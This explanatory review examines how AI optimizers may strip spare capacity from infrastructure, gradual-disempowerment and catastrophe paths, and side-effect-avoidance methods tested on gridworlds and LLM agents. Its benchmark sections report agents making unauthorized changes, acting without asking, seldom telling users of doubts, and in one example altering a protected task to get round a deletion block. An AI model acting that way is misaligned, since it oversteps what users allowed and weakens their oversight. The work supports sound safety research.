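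They make an exception for engineered systems such as energy and traffic, where they say greater efficiency "may well be desirable". The 2025 passage on resilience does not repeat this exception. The Texas blackout suggests the exception is too broad, since a power grid can also be brittle, but the evidence for extending the claim to grids comes from blackout investigations rather than ecology.

Galaz and colleagues also leave open whether AI is simplifying landscapes at all. They expect this to be hard to test because many other things affect land use. Four years later, Schön and colleagues added an interview to the argument but did not measure AI's effect on resilience.

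### From a regional failure to a global one

Suppose a heat wave hits a farming region that has used forecasting tools to cut both its grain stocks and its reserve power. The power fails, and irrigation pumps, cold stores and hospitals all stop at once. Other regions used the same tools and made the same cuts, so they have no spare grain or power to send, and the damage spreads faster than anyone can repair it. Each step in this scenario needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of possible paths to catastrophe and the barriers along them, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that support for one step does not carry over to the next.

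In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but nearly all were working again within two weeks. The incident supports the fear that shared software can fail in many places at once, but it also shows the value of having people who can repair the damage.

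Buying from different vendors may not be enough to avoid this. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of a single model used across critical infrastructure from the linked failure of several models. Linked failure may matter more for slack. Ten forecasting systems trained on data from the same calm decade could all recommend buffers too small for the same shock, even if none malfunctions. This is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it, and in the published results from Amazon and Alibaba, learned systems changed stock levels in opposite directions.

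There is good evidence that essential services depend on one another within a region. In Texas, power cuts stopped gas facilities that supplied power plants. AI adds another mutual dependence. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI is becoming essential to running power grids and communications networks, while data centers need power, water and telecommunications to run AI. A blackout could therefore disable the software that operators would use to end it. How serious this is depends on whether operators can restart the grid without that software.

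The evidence for spread between distant regions is much weaker. A blackout cannot travel between unconnected grids, and supply losses after the Japanese earthquake shrank with each link in the chain. Formal cascade models can produce a system-wide collapse, but their thresholds cannot be used to judge how close real networks are to one. The Covid pandemic is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when every neighbour needs help at once. In early 2020, hospitals in dozens of countries wanted the same masks and ventilators in the same weeks. Many people died, but food and power supplies continued in most countries. The pandemic is evidence about shared shortages and not about AI, because a virus caused the shock.

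Slack also determines how long recovery takes. Suppose a disaster destroys equipment equal to a year of normal factory output. If the factories normally run at 80 percent of capacity, they can replace it in four years without delaying their usual orders. At 95 percent, they need 19 years. Real factories would recover faster by postponing less urgent orders and adding shifts. But if every region had cut its spare capacity, there would be no unaffected region to buy replacements from.

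The last step of the path, from a long disaster to a permanent one, is conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from a permanent loss of human influence. Anyone arguing that extinction could follow has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, even though people live far apart and in different conditions. Lost slack alone does not explain that. It could make a global disaster worse and longer, and millions of people might die even if civilization recovered.

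### Growing dependence without a disaster

Catastrophe might also come without any shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human workers. A state or firm that neglects its workers eventually runs into trouble, so the need for human labor acts as a safety margin that nobody designed. If AI does the work instead, an economy could grow while it stops serving most people. At the extreme, it might no longer maintain the infrastructure and supply chains they need to survive.

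Competition drives the process in this account. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that hand decisions to AI, because the oversight makes them slower and more expensive. This resembles the claim that firms must match their rivals' cuts in stock. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A utility that stops training engineers because it expects full automation in five years could spend ten years with too few engineers if the automation takes fifteen. Human expertise can therefore disappear before AI is ready to replace it, whereas Rohde describes a loss of expertise that begins after AI has taken over some of the work.

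Sienicki and Sienicki accept that dependence could gradually reduce human influence, but they argue that handing over tasks does not by itself show that the loss is permanent. People may keep the right to make the final decision, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A hospital that lets AI plan its admissions can take the job back if it still has planners who are in practice. In that case, automation need not make the hospital less stable.

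The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the outcome depends on whether fallbacks survive, while Kulveit and colleagues predict that competition will remove them. Neither paper measures how often organizations keep a fallback that they seldom use. Toyota kept its chip stocks for ten years, and laws can protect some kinds of slack from competition, as minimum nurse staffing laws do. These cases suggest that the loss of fallbacks is not inevitable, but one carmaker and a few regulated services are weak evidence about a whole economy.

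Part of the prediction is testable. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US economic output has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. A steep and lasting fall would be an early sign that the economy depended less on people, though it would not show that people had lost control of it.

### What Carnegie and RAND recommend

Policy researchers can recommend safeguards without knowing how likely a global collapse is, because most of them would also help in a regional one. Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, want governments and companies to apply established resilience practices to AI in infrastructure now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which still exposes them to cyberattacks. They also expect AI to displace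 workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong.

Kolasky, one of the Carnegie authors, calls in *From Code to Concrete* for stress tests to check that the failure of one component of AI infrastructure cannot cause a system-wide outage. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, a much wider consultation than six interviews. It makes 18 recommendations for US policy and argues that operational resilience should become a central aim. However, it focuses mainly on attackers who use AI, so it adds little on whether optimizers remove slack.

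The most detailed advice comes from *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, which applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI and concludes that countries should plan for regular AI accidents as well as try to prevent them. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators limit what AI agents may do and keep manual or older ways of running their systems, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. Jackson also recommends that data centers be able to shut down one customer's faulty AI without cutting off everyone else, which would loosen what Perrow calls the coupling between customers who share a building. This is hard at present because operators can't easily tell whose system is causing the trouble.

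Another RAND researcher, Price (2026), recommends keeping a reserve of people who can do essential jobs in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Price worries that training could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. The reserve would be spare capacity, and someone would have to pay for it even when AI works well.

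Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. In a hypothetical example, one country or firm adopts advanced AI first, and a rival that follows later with 5 percent lower costs from AI accidents eventually overtakes it. How long this takes depends heavily on how much accidents cost. Suppose each earns 100 a year from AI before accident costs, and the rival starts two years late. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, the rival is ahead after about six and a half years. If they cost 10, that takes 362 years. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less when accidents cost little, and describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest and mostly limited to those who caused them.

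The example also spreads accident costs evenly over time, but slack protects against large, rare losses. Suppose a fallback costs a firm 3 a year and fully protects it from a disaster that would cost 60 and has a one in ten chance of happening each year. On average, the fallback is worth twice its price. But there is a 35 percent chance that ten years pass without a disaster, and a firm with the fallback would then have spent 30 more than a rival without it.

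## How an optimizer could keep slack whose purpose it does not know

Managers can protect slack with a rule if they know what it is for, but an optimizer often has to decide whether to keep slack that nobody has explained. Suppose an AI agent runs a site's budget, and its objective counts only costs. The budget includes a standby generator that costs 1 unit a month. The agent has never seen anyone use the generator, so selling it seems to save money without losing anything.

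The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the classic advice for such cases in 1929. Someone who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it should find out why people put it there before deciding whether to remove it. Under this principle, known as Chesterton's fence, not knowing a purpose is a reason to wait. Applied strictly, it would also require keeping the generator forever if the person who bought it had left without explaining why, and it would have required keeping the piles of defective parts at the General Motors engine plant.

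AI researchers have proposed several methods that apply the principle by degrees. Between 2017 and 2020, they tested most of the early ones in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Comparable tests on LLM agents are much more recent.

### Inferring a purpose from what people have kept

People could have sold the generator and did not, which is some evidence that it has a purpose. Suppose one idle machine in ten has one. Staff would have kept a useful generator with probability 0.95 and a useless one with probability 0.3, because waste can survive through inertia. The probability that this generator has a purpose is then

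(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

The generator is therefore worth keeping if its purpose, supposing it has one, is worth more than about 4 a month.

The estimate depends heavily on how often people keep useless things. If a strict finance department would have kept a useless generator only 5 percent of the time, the probability that the generator has a purpose rises to 68 percent. If nobody has ever reviewed the equipment, useless generators survive as often as useful ones and the probability stays at 10 percent. An agent should therefore be most careful at firms that have already cut the most. But once AI agents have made the cuts for several years, what remains will partly reflect the agents' objectives, so it will be weaker evidence of what people want.

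Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It considers many objectives that a person, Alice, might have had, and favors those that best explain the state in which the robot finds the world:

P(present state | objective) = sum of P(past | objective) over every past that ends in the present state

The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of the inferred objective and the one its designer gave it.

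In one gridworld, a robot had instructions to reach a door, and the shortest path ran through a vase. Alice had lived with the vase without breaking it, so an algorithm inferred that she cared about it, and the robot walked around it. The algorithm succeeded in four of five environments. In one of them, a toy train needed a new battery, which the robot's instructions did not mention. Two methods that penalized change failed there because they counted putting in the battery as a side effect.

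In the fifth environment, the vase stood where Alice had no reason to walk, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. Likewise, if no budget review has ever covered an annex, the survival of a generator there is no evidence that anyone wants to keep it. But the robot avoided the vase when the algorithm was not given Alice's starting point, because the algorithm then accounted for routes on which she might have broken it.

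In the battery test, one of two batteries was already gone, and the algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted a working train and that she did not want batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished between the two. An optimizer can therefore mistake a reserve that people have drawn on for something they wanted to get rid of.

The method cannot infer the value of protection that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there. Many of the substitutes that save Perrow's loosely coupled systems are also there by luck. The method also needs a full model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features that might matter. If backup power is not on the list, the method cannot infer that anyone values it.

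If an optimizer keeps every generator that has a 26 percent chance of serving a purpose, about three in four of them will serve none. Keeping them all is worthwhile for a hospital but not for a car park.

### Penalties for lost options

An agent can also protect the generator without guessing its purpose, if its designer subtracts points for actions that leave fewer things possible afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

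score = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the baseline is a state to compare with, such as the one the site would be in if the agent had done nothing. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R measures how easily the agent can reach a state. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there.

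Suppose the site has 100 possible states, all immediately reachable, and the generator supplies power in 20 of them. Selling the generator permanently makes those 20 unreachable, which is a deviation of 0.2. If the agent could replace it within three months, and each month of delay lowers R by 10 percent, the deviation is only about 0.05. The penalty is larger for slack that is harder to replace, as it should be.

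The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds to expose bad incentives, and the table shows their equivalents in the generator example.

| Baseline | What the agent did in the test | What it might do with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner could not eat it | Stop staff from scrapping a worn-out generator |
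| The state if the agent had never acted | Saved a vase for a reward, then put it back where it would break | Repair a failing generator for a reward, then break it again |
| The state if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither | Neither |

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of extra goals and penalized any change in how well it could pursue them:

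penalty = λ × (total change in attainable value) / (total attainable value if the agent does nothing)

The extra goals can be random. In the gridworld tests, five of them were enough to prevent side effects, although none described what to avoid. Turner and colleagues conclude that the ability to pursue one goal is linked to the ability to pursue others. If λ was above 1, however, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and removed all its other options.

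This method works well for protecting a generator, because almost every goal needs electricity. Losing a spare part for one old pump would affect very few random goals, so the method would give the part little protection. The method also penalizes gains in ability, to keep the agent from resisting shutdown. It would therefore discourage the agent from renting a second generator before a storm.

The penalty may also be too small to protect slack that has a recurring cost. Suppose the site's five extra goals have a total attainable value of 40, and selling the generator changes it by 6. With λ at 0.67, the default in the tests, the penalty is 0.10. If a month's work scores 1 and the sale adds 0.05 a month, the penalty outweighs the first month's saving. But the penalty applies only once, so by the third month the total saving exceeds it. This problem did not arise in the gridworlds because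 the reward came only once. Applying the penalty every month would fix it, but the second baseline in the table does that, and it led the agent to put the vase back.

Both penalties fail when the agent has never seen the slack in use, which is the case that matters most here. Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from the states and moves their agent had encountered. An agent that has never encountered a power cut may predict the same future with and without the generator, so selling it would carry little or no penalty. If the generator is leased instead, the agent can let the lease lapse without penalty, because doing nothing is the baseline.

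A later method makes the designer's guesses about the future explicit. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a bonus for tasks that the agent might have to do later:

bonus = sum over future tasks of (chance of the task × value the agent could still achieve)

If one future task in 50 needs standby power and is worth 100, the generator adds 2 to the bonus. With one new task a month, that is twice the generator's cost. The paper also compares the agent with a default policy, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing losses it would not have caused, but leaves open how to choose that policy. The list of tasks has the same weakness as the list of disruptions in a worst-case search, because the generator adds nothing to the bonus if the list contains no power cut.

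None of these methods transfers easily to LLM agents. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and an agent that reads messages and edits files has far too many states for that. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a possible substitute by estimating from text records how strongly an agent influences what happens later. But Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that total control can stay the same when one option replaces another, so this measure might show no loss if an agent swapped the generator for a forklift.

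*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by having weaker models score each action against a safe default. In a text adventure game, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. The method's penalty grows after a violation and shrinks after harmless steps, so a long period without violations would weaken it. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

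### Doubt about the objective

An agent can treat its stated objective as a clue to what people want, not as the whole of it. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent estimates which true objectives could have led a sensible designer to write the stated one:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective)

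The first factor on the right is high if the stated objective leads to behavior that also does well under the true objective in the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer was thinking of sites without generators. "Cut costs" and "cut costs but keep backup power" would have led to the same behavior there, so the agent cannot tell which the designer meant. In the original experiments, a robot came across lava, which its designer had not thought about. The robot went around the lava because it could not rule out that lava was very bad.

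An agent that is unsure of its objective will keep the generator only if it also acts cautiously. Suppose it gives a 10 percent chance to an objective that values backup power at 5 a month. Keeping the generator is then worth 0.5 a month on average and costs 1, so an agent that maximizes the average will sell it. An agent that plans for the worst plausible objective will keep it, but it will also keep everything else that some plausible objective values, such as broken chairs.

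According to Krakovna and colleagues, inverse reward design assumes that the stated objective is correct for the training environment. If the training sites had idle generators and no power cuts, the agent would infer that its designer approved of selling generators.

Doubt also gives an agent a reason to ask. If the generator has a 26 percent chance of serving a real purpose, as estimated earlier, and that purpose would be worth 10 a month, keeping the generator without asking is worth 1.6 a month on average. Asking first, and keeping it only if it has a purpose, is worth 2.3. Asking therefore adds about 0.7 a month, provided that someone still knows the answer.

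### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from what people normally do. Jessica Taylor, who proposed it in 2016, starts from the range of actions that people would take in the agent's place and how often they would take each one. A 10 percent quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the best tenth. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was among people, and the rest drop out, so for any action

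chance under the quantilizer ≤ chance among people / 0.1

If people would sell an idle generator 1 percent of the time, the quantilizer sells it at most 10 percent of the time, whereas a full optimizer always sells it. By the same reasoning, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times what people would cause. Both limits hold even if the agent has no information about what the generator is for.

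The limit applies to a single decision. If the agent decides again every month, with a 10 percent chance of selling each time, the generator has a 72 percent chance of being sold within a year. People with a 1 percent chance of selling each month would sell it in 11 percent of years. Having the 10 percent quantilizer choose a whole year's plan at once does not help, because the limit becomes 11 percent divided by 0.1, which is more than 100 percent. A 50 percent quantilizer would sell in at most 23 percent of years, but its plans would be no better than a random pick from the better half of people's plans.

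The method tends to repeat people's usual choices, even when those choices keep waste or cut slack. In an industry where managers sell only 8 percent of their idle generators, a 10 percent quantilizer may still sell 80 percent.

Developers of language models often use a looser version of the same idea. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model during reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues proved that some amount of a similar penalty is better than none, but this penalty does not limit how likely any one action can become. At a penalty strength of 1, an action that the original model takes 1 percent of the time rises to 2.7 percent if it gains 1 point of reward, and to 60 percent if it gains 5. A large enough saving would lead the agent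 to sell the generator almost every time.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimizers run down whatever their objectives omit, also worked out when regular revision prevents this. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

sensitivity = extra value from a little more of the attribute / extra resources it uses

At each review, people put the most sensitive attributes into the objective. The program improves those attributes until the next review, and true value rises as long as the program does not move too far.

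In the hospital whose throughput and spare beds share one limit, a small change in whichever is scarcer always matters more. Managers would reward throughput until the hospital had equal amounts of both, which is the best balance, and then stop.

The proof assumes that the program wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. Without that assumption, the safest choice is to switch the program off at once. The program must also change the world slowly relative to how often managers review its objective. This is a serious problem for a site with a single generator, because an agent can sell it in a day and managers may review the objective only once a quarter. A site with ten generators could allow one sale per review, so losing them all would take more than two years.

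Managers must also know during the review how much they value each attribute. After a quiet quarter, they have no new reason to value backup power more.

A stricter rule would require the program to hold constant everything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the stated objective is then a real gain. They also prove that a program can reach the best possible state if at each review it may trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. But they expect it to be hard to make a program leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. Under this rule, the program would also keep a useless generator until someone added standby power to the list of things it may trade.

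### Trial removal

An agent could disconnect the generator without selling it, then wait to see whether anyone needs it. IT departments do this with old servers and call it a scream test.

A three-year trial with no complaints is only weak evidence that the site doesn't need the generator. If the site needed it in 8 percent of months, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 36 quiet months in a row, so the trial is compatible with a monthly need of up to about 8 percent. At that rate, the generator is worth its cost if being without it once would do more than 12.5 times its monthly cost in damage. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent would take a trial of 25 years with no complaints.

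A trial works well for slack that people use often. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 26 percent chance that the generator has a purpose. Three years in which nobody needs the generator would reduce that estimate to almost nothing if the purpose would come up in a quarter of all months, but only to 21 percent if it would come up once a decade.

Trials also save little money, because the site still pays to store the generator. A generator left unused for three years may not start, so a trial can destroy the slack.

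A trial is safe only if someone can reverse it before the need becomes urgent. Researchers have begun to classify the actions of LLM agents by reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action exactly restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) also gives scores for partial reversibility. On its scale, selling the generator and buying it back at a 30 percent loss could score 0.7, and scrapping one that nobody can replace would score 0.

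In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 software tools and built a guard that asks for approval before actions that are hard to undo. It caught the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing caught 18. The guard added nine approval requests over 1,209 ordinary runs, so this kind of caution can cause few interruptions. But the experiments showed that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what changed afterwards. Similarly, a disconnected generator that is easy to reconnect becomes harder to reconnect once someone rewires the switch room.

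Software companies can remove real waste with some confidence. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses LLM agents to delete old feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn features on and off. According to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the agents first search for every piece of code that refers to a flag, and an engineer confirms the plan. Each agent then edits a separate copy of the code and runs tests, which must cover at least 95 percent of the changed lines. These checks work because everything that depends on a flag is already in the code. A similar search of a physical site's records can't establish that its slack is unnecessary, because the slack may be needed for a future storm.

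### How LLM agents treat things that look unused

Side-effect benchmarks measure whether an agent damages something else while doing its job. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success", for example when a coding agent finishes its task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The finished task may reassure the user, so the damage can go unnoticed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorized in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of runs that achieved the goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs, although they were instructed to ask.

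A stricter confirmation rule cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark counts any change the user did not permit, harmful or not, so these figures don't measure damage. Most of the models tested are no longer the latest.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the generator example. They asked agents to delete or deactivate records, such as a folder or a staff account. Some records were empty, and others had one item that depended on them, such as a file or a project. The search result included a count, so an agent could see that something was there. The table shows how often 27 earlier models went ahead.

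| User's request | Record was empty | Record had one item |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the record was empty | 95% | 28% |
| Did not say so | 83% | 67% |

The agents were far more careful when the user gave a reason they could check. Telling an agent to sell the generator "because nobody has used it since 2020" may therefore be safer than giving no reason, if the agent can see a log that proves the reason wrong.

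The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted on a false claim. But their caution depended on a visible sign of trouble. In another set of tasks, the user asked to change one record, but two matched the description. The newest models never went ahead when the search results counted or listed the second record, but they did in 93 to 100 percent of runs when the results showed only the first and no sign of another.

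Zhao and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. If everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks someone. So if no log, invoice or memo distinguishes a useful generator from a useless one, even a perfect reasoner must either keep both kinds or sell both at the same rate.

General warnings have the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized. When the search hid any second record, the instruction made most of the earlier models much less likely to act, but the drop was about as large when only one record existed. In the generator example, such an instruction would save useful generators and useless ones at nearly the same rate.

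People can object to a trial removal only if they know about it, and making an action reversible did not make agents more open about it. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool for restoring records, models that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 models that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

Agents can also treat a safeguard as an obstacle. In an example from *LCO* (2026), an agent had instructions to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. One was called "Test critical system component" and was still in progress. The system blocked the deletion because other work depended on the tasks. The agent then tried to alter a protected task so that the deletion would go through, even though the block was a clear sign that the safeguard had a purpose.

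Training may make optimizers more likely to remove slack whose purpose they do not know. *Tev* (2026) describes a set of training environments for agents, including one in which the agent must find ways to cut a cloud computing bill. The expected answers include deleting an idle network gateway and releasing an unattached internet address. Both may well be waste, but an agent rewarded for many such tasks could learn to delete idle things, unless some of the tasks contain idle items it should keep.

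There is less research on training agents to avoid side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in language models by testing finished agents. In the paper's experiments, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when it was unclear.

All these tests use records, files and messages, where evidence of a purpose already exists somewhere. Like the ordering experiments, they do not include a reserve that sits unused for years before it is needed.

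### Paying to find out

Asking what each idle item is for can cost less than keeping them all. Suppose a firm has 100 idle items like the generator, of which 26 have a purpose. Keeping all of them costs 100 a month, and 74 of that is waste. If it costs 5 to find out what each item is for, the firm spends 500 once and recovers it in about seven months by removing the useless items. If staff can identify only half of the useless items, it takes about 14 months. The calculation fails if the people who knew what the items were for have left, which is more likely at a firm that has cut its experienced staff.

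A firm can make a reserve's purpose easier to find by recording, when it buys the reserve, what event it is for and who can approve its removal. For the generator, this might be one line in the equipment register stating that it powers the flood pumps if the grid fails. An agent that reads this entry doesn't have to infer the purpose from past behavior or wait for a storm. The entry needs a review date because the site may later move its pumps or buy batteries, and the entry would then protect a generator that is no longer needed.
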